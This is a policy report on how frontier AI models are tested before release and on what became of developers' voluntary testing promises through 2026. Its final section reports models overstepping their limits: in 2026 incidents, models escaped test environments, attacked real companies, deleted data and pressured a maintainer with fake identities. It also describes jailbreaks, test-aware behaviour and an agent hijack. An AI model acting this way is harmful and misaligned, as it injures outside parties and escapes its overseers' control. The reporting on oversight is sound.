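That October Biden made one part of the arrangement compulsory by executive order. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations had to report their safety test results to the government. They could still release a model after reporting a bad result. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and federal scientists who wanted to examine a model before release again needed its developer's consent.

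Developers first promised governments access to their models in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. A group of governments and leading developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. China signed the summit's general declaration but did not join the testing plan. The British chair set out the plan in a statement but did not specify how early a government would get a model or how long it could keep testing. Britain set up the body now called UK AISI to do its share of the work.

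In May 2024 sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a second summit, in Seoul. Each company promised to assess its models before release and to publish a policy defining the risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its own limit.

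The Seoul commitments are the clearest case of developers linking a bad test result to a decision not to release a model. But each company set its own limit and judged whether a model had crossed it. Government testing was optional. The companies said they would consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders took part.

### The American agreements of 2024 and 2026

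CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to its announcement, it would receive major new models from both companies "prior to and following their public release". It planned to do joint research with the companies and to suggest safety improvements, in collaboration with UK AISI. The announcement did not define a "major" model or set a minimum period for testing.

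On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* summarises the new terms, which cover evaluation before release, further assessment afterwards and research on AI security. Developers may also give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed.

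Together the agreements covered five of the most important American developers, but not Meta or Amazon, which had both signed the 2023 White House commitments. They didn't cover Chinese developers either. CAISI can test some models without the developer's permission, but only after they are public. In September 2025, for example, it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download them.

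CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. If all of them took place after the first agreements, CAISI averaged about two a month. The total does not show how many different models CAISI examined, how thoroughly it tested each one or how many results led a developer to change something. CAISI has published detailed reports on only a few of the evaluations.

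### How a pre-deployment evaluation runs

A developer normally keeps the model on its own computers and gives the testers remote access to a late version. The testers may ask it questions, or connect it to software tools and set it tasks that take many steps, such as breaking into a practice computer network. They usually run the same tests on older models for comparison.

Safeguards can hide what a model is capable of. In a hypothetical case, a model knows the correct answers to 60 of 100 questions about making a dangerous pathogen, but its safeguards make it refuse 57 of those 60. A tester using the public version would see only three correct answers, while an attacker who got around the safeguards could get all 60. Testers therefore want one version with the safeguards reduced, to see what the model can do, and another with them switched on, to see how easily someone could defeat them.

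The tests mainly cover risks to national security, especially cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Testers have also measured how well models write software and carry out AI research. These tests leave out many ordinary harms, so a model could do well on all of them and still give customers bad medical advice.

The testers send their findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them. OpenAI has described one such exchange about ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. Early access in July 2025 helped CAISI understand the system, but CAISI found two security flaws only after the release, when it attacked the version customers could use. Combined with another technique, the flaws let an attacker take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

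Publication is also voluntary. A developer may mention the government's tests in its system card, and the institutes may publish their own report, but the agreements as announced do not oblige either to release full results. Withholding some details is reasonable, because a complete account of how a model helped with a weapon would help someone trying to build one. But outsiders often cannot tell whether a published summary is short because the tests found no problems or because the findings were withheld.

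### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The American and British institutes carried out their first joint pre-deployment evaluation in the autumn of 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and they compared the model with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

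| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges (US) | 32.5% solved | 35% solved |
| Cybersecurity tasks at "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% solved | 29% solved |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks (UK) | 66% solved | 64% solved |

In the machine-learning test, a score of 0% meant that Claude had not improved the model it was given, and 100% meant it had matched the best human improvement.

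The two cybersecurity results point in opposite directions. On the American test, the models differed by only one challenge, 13 solved against 14, which is too small a gap to mean much. The British test used a different mix of challenges, many of them kept private so that a model could not have seen the answers in its training data. Having two laboratories helped, because either result alone could have been misleading about whether the new model was better at hacking.

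The American testers tried publicly known "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions, and most got past the built-in safeguards. The British testers also routinely got past the safeguards. The institutes noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024 and said that both institutes had tested it. The institutes published their report four weeks later, on 19 November, so the first customers could not read the results. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. They did not set a pass mark, so even the jailbreak results could not count as a failure, and Anthropic still decided whether to release the model.

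### The June 2026 order and the unpublished framework

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*), which set up a second route for government review. Khan notes that OpenAI published its own proposal for federal rules the same week. The company was already voluntarily letting CAISI test its models, but it wanted Congress to decide what the country would require.

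Trump's AI order lets developers give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks for a 30-day review. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that participation is voluntary and that the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch. The 1938 drug law also gave officials a limited time to examine a new product, but they could refuse to allow its sale.

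The order left the details to a framework, which the administration finalised in August. On 4 August officials discussed it at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government was not releasing the document and that smaller developers were unhappy. They had reason to be, because a company that has not seen the rules cannot easily tell whether they cover its next model or what a review would involve.

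On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework. The coalition praised the administration's efforts but insisted that the framework "must be public and should be developed in a transparent manner". It was particularly concerned about a confidential process that gave the government priority access to frontier models. ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, has posted the letter online. CBS News reported the same month that the framework was still not public.

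Some secrecy is defensible, because publishing the exact cyberattacks that agencies try would help developers prepare for the test and might help attackers. That reason does not apply to basic rules such as which models qualify, how long agencies keep them and what happens when agencies find a problem. The AMA's Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry published its ten rules for medicines while letting makers keep their manufacturing processes secret.

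### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page document at a White House lunch. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump posted it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI.

*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Other reports list xAI under the name of its owner, SpaceX. The White House's account of a later meeting does the same, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

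The idea for the accord came from Meta. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, discussed it with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner and then circulated a draft, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but neither company signed, although Microsoft had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models. Meta and Nvidia signed but do not appear in CAISI's announcements.

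The companies agreed to four layers of control, which The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) sets out:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
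- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the auditors and the teams running the controls

The controls are meant in part to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Duball quotes the last words as "intended ways", presumably by mistake, since the promise would then make no sense.

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, whereas the CAISI agreements have government scientists test the model. The auditor mainly judges whether the company's controls operate as intended, which is useful if those controls cover the right danger. Massengill could have passed such an audit in 1937, because its procedure for new medicines did not cover toxicity.

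The choice of auditor is another weak point. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from a rule requiring accreditation, but the question is fair. American toy makers must use a laboratory that the CPSC has accredited, whereas the AI companies have not named anyone to decide who is qualified to inspect them.

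Opinions of the accord differed mostly over whether self-regulation was a good place to start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered the accord in many ways a positive step that left other questions open. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was only a start.

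The developers' agreement originally had no dates or penalties. A federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, began working on the dates. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that the task force had told developers to report incidents in which their models misbehaved. On 3 December, the task force's leaders met the six companies and agreed on the first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these deadlines from the White House's statement.

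| What each company agreed to do | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

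Anyone can check whether a company has announced a plan, and a company can easily prove that it has hired an auditor, but the quality of the work is harder to check. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish and have not promised to publish the findings. The auditors may also start before the internal standards they need are ready, because those are due a month after the hiring deadline. The last commitment is weaker still, because a company that holds no board meeting can say that it aimed to hold one.

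A newer pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, is broader. It consists of ten principles for responsible AI development, which the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, drafted after King Charles III hosted a meeting in Scotland. LaCasse reported on 4 December in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies supporting it.

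### Who can stop a release

Under all the main texts, the developer can release a model even if government testers or its own auditor object to it. The texts differ in who examines the model and in what the developer has promised to do about a bad result.

| Text | Who does the checking | Promised response to a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Company staff and outside experts | A public report on the model's limits and risks |
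| Bletchley plan, November 2023 | Governments and developers together | None specified |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The company, with outsiders "as appropriate" | No release if the risk stays above the company's own limit |
| CAISI agreements, 2024 and 2026 | CAISI, sometimes with UK AISI | None announced, though CAISI sends the company its findings |
| Executive order, June 2026 | National security agencies | Unknown while the framework is secret |
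| White House accord, September 2026 | An internal team and a hired auditor | A report to a board committee |

Some commentators claim that the administration already works by approval in practice, regardless of the documents' terms. The claim has some merit. The same government that asks for early access also buys AI, investigates companies and controls exports, so a developer may hesitate to ignore an official's request to wait. The Super Intelligence Force has warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", which suggests that companies are not free to decline. The December deadlines also show that officials can get companies to accept new terms without a law.

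But this pressure falls well short of pre-market approval, since none of the published texts requires a developer to wait for a favourable answer. A developer can skip the review in the June order without violating the order, and Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing the accord, which Trump called only "morally binding". Trump also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and doubted that outsiders could easily examine such complex models.

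The claim would be stronger if officials had told a developer not to release a finished model and the developer had obeyed against its own judgement. The agreements and the accord don't provide for such an instruction. The August framework might include a procedure for requesting a delay, and companies might treat a request as an order, but nobody outside the process can check this until the administration publishes the document.

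## Whether AI developers kept their testing promises

The AI agreements leave every release decision to the developer, so their value depends on how developers behave. The evidence on their behavior comes from a few systematic scorecards, the developers' own system cards and press reports about who got access to which model. The leading American developers have mostly let governments test their models since late 2024, but they have been less reliable about publishing results on time. Nobody has publicly documented a case in which a failed outside test kept a model off the market.

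### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined a year later. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company used outside testers. A company got a point for a question if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

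The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced models. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public safety information with a government, because of their 2024 agreements with the institute that became CAISI in 2025. They were also the only companies that had tested their models against every type of risk listed in the commitments.

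Scores were especially low for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper reports an average of 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the higher figure cannot be right if, as the paper also reports, none of the other five companies scored above two-thirds.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because companies had promised to publish only some of this information and have good reasons to keep security measures quiet. Some of the high scores are also too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produced either. The study did not compare companies' conduct before and after they signed, so readers cannot tell from the scores whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour.

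### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies on intolerable risks by the next summit, in February 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in 2025, including ten of the original sixteen. xAI's policy was at first only a draft.

Judging whether a company's policy is any good is harder than checking whether it has published one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) attempts to judge quality as part of a wider review. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The scale runs from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3).

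| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
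| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

Among the weaker companies, signing the Seoul commitments made little visible difference to the grades the experts gave their safety frameworks. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), xAI and the French company Mistral signed and got a D-, a D and an F, respectively. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, got a D- and an F.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and its experts graded safety practices whether or not a company had promised them. But the index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped specific pledges to pause on their own if a model approached certain danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

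At Seoul, companies promised not to release a model that was too dangerous, and the promise had no exception for pressure from competitors. A developer can still argue that pausing alone would only help less careful competitors. Each company sets its own limit, so it can loosen the limit without formally breaking the promise.

### Early access in Britain, 2024 and 2025

UK AISI had access to Google's Gemini Ultra before its release, according to *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, a brief summary of a Financial Times report from February 2024. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the institute to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk.

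That spring Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without having given the institute early access. Anthropic had not given the institute early access to its latest models either. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, objected to companies "jumping through hoops" in every country and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said his company was working with the British institute. It is debatable whether any of them had broken a promise, because the Bletchley plan did not specify which models governments would get or when.

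Access then improved. The American and British institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that autumn and published a joint report. CyberScoop describes deeper cooperation between May and August 2025, when UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent from helping people make weapons. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models without safeguards and internal policy guidance. ChatGPT Agent came out in July and GPT-5 in August, so at least some of this work happened before release.

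These tests do lead companies to fix problems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Davies, a computer scientist at the institute, said companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". This is good evidence that outside testing changes products, although both the testers and the companies have an interest in presenting their cooperation as a success. It does not show how many gaps remained when the models went on sale.

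### Late reports and short tests in 2025

Three releases in 2025 drew complaints about late or missing reports:

- **Gemini 2.5 Pro.** Google released the model on 25 March but did not publish a model card until 16 April. It explained that the March release was experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which it denied.
- **GPT-4.1.** OpenAI released the model in April without a system card, because it did not consider it a frontier model. In May it put some safety results for GPT-4.1 on a new web page.
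- **Grok 4.** xAI released the model in July without a report. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said xAI had tested it for dangerous capabilities. A model card followed in August.

OpenAI had the best excuse, because the 2023 White House commitments it signed covered only models more powerful than any on the market, and it was already selling stronger models than GPT-4.1. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, which was a weaker excuse because the public could use the model. xAI never signed the White House commitments, but at Seoul it had promised to be open about how it managed risks.

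Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3, in at least one respect. It gave UK AISI access to the model before release, according to a parliamentary question reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Testers also complained about having too little time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, whereas GPT-4 had gone through months of tests. OpenAI replied that automation had made its evaluations more efficient. Both accounts may be accurate, since a computer can run thousands of questions overnight, but people still need time to invent new attacks. Developers seldom publish the start and end dates of outside testing, so it is hard to tell whether testing periods have lengthened since.

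### What the newer system cards contain

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, with a *System Card* (2026) of more than 200 pages dated the same day. The company ran most of the tests itself, but outside evaluators' findings also contributed to the launch decision. METR's results agreed with Anthropic's judgement that the model posed a low risk of speeding up AI research dangerously. Anthropic was also following disclosure rules in California and the European Union, so voluntary promises may not fully explain the card's level of detail.

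The card also includes a test of the ability to run covert influence campaigns, in which a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for one of Anthropic's own danger thresholds. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people and had become too easy to separate strong models from stronger ones. Those objections are reasonable, but Anthropic was deciding whether the result counted while also selling the model.

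OpenAI also published unfavourable findings about a model it released. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes outside attacks on the safeguards and the repairs that followed, and reports that the model resisted such attacks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

A long system card can still be hard to check. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian institute, compared Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with its earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, partly because those results depended on Anthropic's private testing tools. OpenAI and Google had similar practices, and Anthropic disclosed more than they did on some matters, such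 as how its model compared with competitors.

That card included a clearly bad result from an outside tester, UK AISI, which found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks. Anthropic published the finding, but Simula's researchers objected that it appeared beneath a reassuring headline. Voluntary publication made that criticism possible, but it left Anthropic to decide how prominently to report the result.

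### Government tests of the main 2026 models

The public record of government testing in 2026 is patchy, and most of it concerns Britain.

| Model | Release | What is known about government testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, selected partners only | UK AISI had access and published results that month |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Anthropic's system card includes results from UK AISI |
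| GPT-5.6 | From June, in stages | US officials asked for a limited launch, but no test results are public |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before launch |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | UK AISI tested it before launch |

UK AISI gave Mythos Preview demanding tests, including a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. According to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a skilled human hacker would need 20 hours. The institute could measure the danger, but it has no regulatory power to decide whether that success rate was too high.

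CAISI may have tested all of these models. An American official said in September that government policy was to review every new frontier model first. The official did not name the models that agencies had examined, so it is unclear whether the policy was followed for each one.

### Washington's request for first access

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted users. UK AISI did not have Mythos, the version that would have shown most clearly what the model could do.

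According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first major model a developer had kept from UK AISI before launch. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 reports about OpenAI and Meta, unless it refers only to the period since early access became routine. Anthropic said that access was initially limited to American organisations and that it was working with the US government to expand access.

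Later that month, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026, City AM) reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until the US government had tested them. An administration official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before allies received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) credits Politico with breaking the story and says a British official confirmed it. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

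Koopman wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already complied by withholding Mythos 5.1. The timing makes this plausible, but neither Anthropic nor the White House has published the request or said when it was made. UK AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release that month, so it still had access to at least one American model.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the loss of access a "worrying precedent" and said UK AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent tests mandatory. Under such a law, Britain could have refused to let an American company sell an untested model there, much as many countries do with genetically modified crops, although Washington might still have told the company not to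 comply with the testing requirement.

The US government dropped its request within weeks. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported on 12 October that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without displeasing the administration. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the change, according to the Telegraph. Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Narayan was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

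Outside testers in earlier voluntary regimes mainly needed the maker's cooperation, but UK AISI also needs the cooperation of the maker's government, which may have its own reasons for keeping a model within the country.

Political control is also a concern in the United States. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Government scientists are independent of the developers whose models they test, but they may not be independent of politicians.

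### Releases that were delayed or restricted

Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a developer holding back a finished model because of its dangers. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not released the model to the public because it could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws. Anthropic made that decision itself and still gave selected partners access. The case shows that a worrying test result can lead a developer to limit a release, but not that an outside tester can force it to.

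The US government intervened twice in June 2026. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and a few days later received an export-control directive to cut off all foreign nationals' access to them, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company shut both models down for everyone. The government later allowed a limited return of Mythos 5 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. The directive was closer to a compulsory recall than to a voluntary test, because Anthropic had to obey it and the models were already on sale.

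The White House then asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* for CNN. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warning that the administration was departing from its own pro-innovation strategy "at our peril".

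The case of GPT-5.6 gives some support to the claim that American developers already need approval in practice. OpenAI had good reason to accept a government request, because a competitor had just lost two products to a government order. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reported that the promised voluntary review process did not yet exist, and commented that working with the government on a launch "doesn't seem all that voluntary". Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*, however, quotes an official who insisted that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

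None of these reports identifies a test that GPT-5.6 failed. CNN's source said OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. Government tests may have contributed to that view, or officials may have relied on what OpenAI told them.

### What secrecy hides

In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI the same early access to their models as Google had given to Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models it tests. The institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies.

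Even politicians can struggle to get answers. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in a letter to UK AISI's director that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to the committee's request for a meeting.

Without published government test results, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed, failed and was fixed, failed and was released anyway, or was never submitted for testing. They also cannot calculate how often tests find serious problems or how often developers ignore the testers' advice.

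Governments could publish each model's name, its test dates and whether the developer fixed the main problems, and this information would give attackers little help.

### Developers outside the agreements

Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index have not announced testing agreements with CAISI: Meta, Mistral and the three Chinese developers. An agreement does not guarantee good practice. xAI got a D- for risk assessment two months after its agreement became public, although that was probably too soon for testing to have changed much.

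Secrecy around the White House's August framework may create more holdouts. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that companies the government had not briefed would stay out of the review process. The process also covers only "closed" models, which developers keep on their own computers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

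That leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Some are less capable than the best closed models, so they may pose less danger at release. But testing before release matters more for an open model, because its developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded or force those people to install better safeguards.

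## The AI incidents of 2026 and the move toward binding rules

Disasters preceded several of the laws that ended voluntary testing, most clearly the poisonings of 1937. AI has not caused a disaster on that scale. But in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into outsiders' computer systems, often during safety tests. No deaths or injuries have come to light. Congress was already considering binding rules, and the incidents strengthened the case for them.

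### Models in other people's systems

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached outside systems. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own after checking about 141,000 records of hacking tests, and it found a fourth in August. Anthropic describes the results in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026):

- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.
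- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It copied user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a fault in the contractor's test set-up connected them anyway. In July the company called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had explained away good evidence that the internet was real and had acted recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when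 the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic also admitted that its audits before release had not led it to expect behaviour this serious. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting signs of whether it was simulated or real. The toy standard similarly once failed to cover loose magnets. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

The British government's testers, UK AISI, also had an incident. Their *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the institute deliberately gave seven models internet access. In 10 runs, investigators counted a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.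 The institute found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

UK AISI's figure of ten runs out of 122 is about 8%. The first three Anthropic incidents involved six of about 141,000 runs, or roughly one in 23,500. The two rates are not comparable, because UK AISI had opened internet access on purpose, while Anthropic counted every test in which a model might have found a way online.

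In October, UK AISI followed up with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person who was not part of the exercise did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also mentioned more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may not carry over to real work.

Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. CNN reported Meta's case in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had gained access to three companies' systems. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, though not all involved outside systems.

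### How long disclosure took

The most politically damaging case may be in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June. The government did not find out until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

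| Incident | When it happened | Who learned of it, and when | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's test | 25 to 28 July | The public, on 4 August | One week |
| Medicare portal | June | The Australian government, in September | Three months |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | The public, in September | Eight months |

UK AISI was quick partly because a security alert exposed the problem while the test was still running. In the Opus 4.6 case, most of the delay arose because Anthropic had not noticed what had happened. Its first search missed a set of records, which staff found only when gathering material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious. Mattel had no recalls for lead paint until it started finding lead, and other AI developers may similarly have incidents that they have not looked for.

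### Rules already in force

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but they do not have to use any. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the idea as letting companies design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. It supports the law as a first step but warns that California still has to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

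The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares an early federal draft with the laws in California and New York. The state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes harm such as death, injury or loss of property, although they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A developer could therefore argue that it had no duty to report most of the 2026 incidents, since nobody was hurt.

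New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and also stops short of compulsory outside testing.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful models to test them, including with adversarial attacks, and to reduce serious risks, though developers can do the testing themselves. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can now evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). Developers still do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

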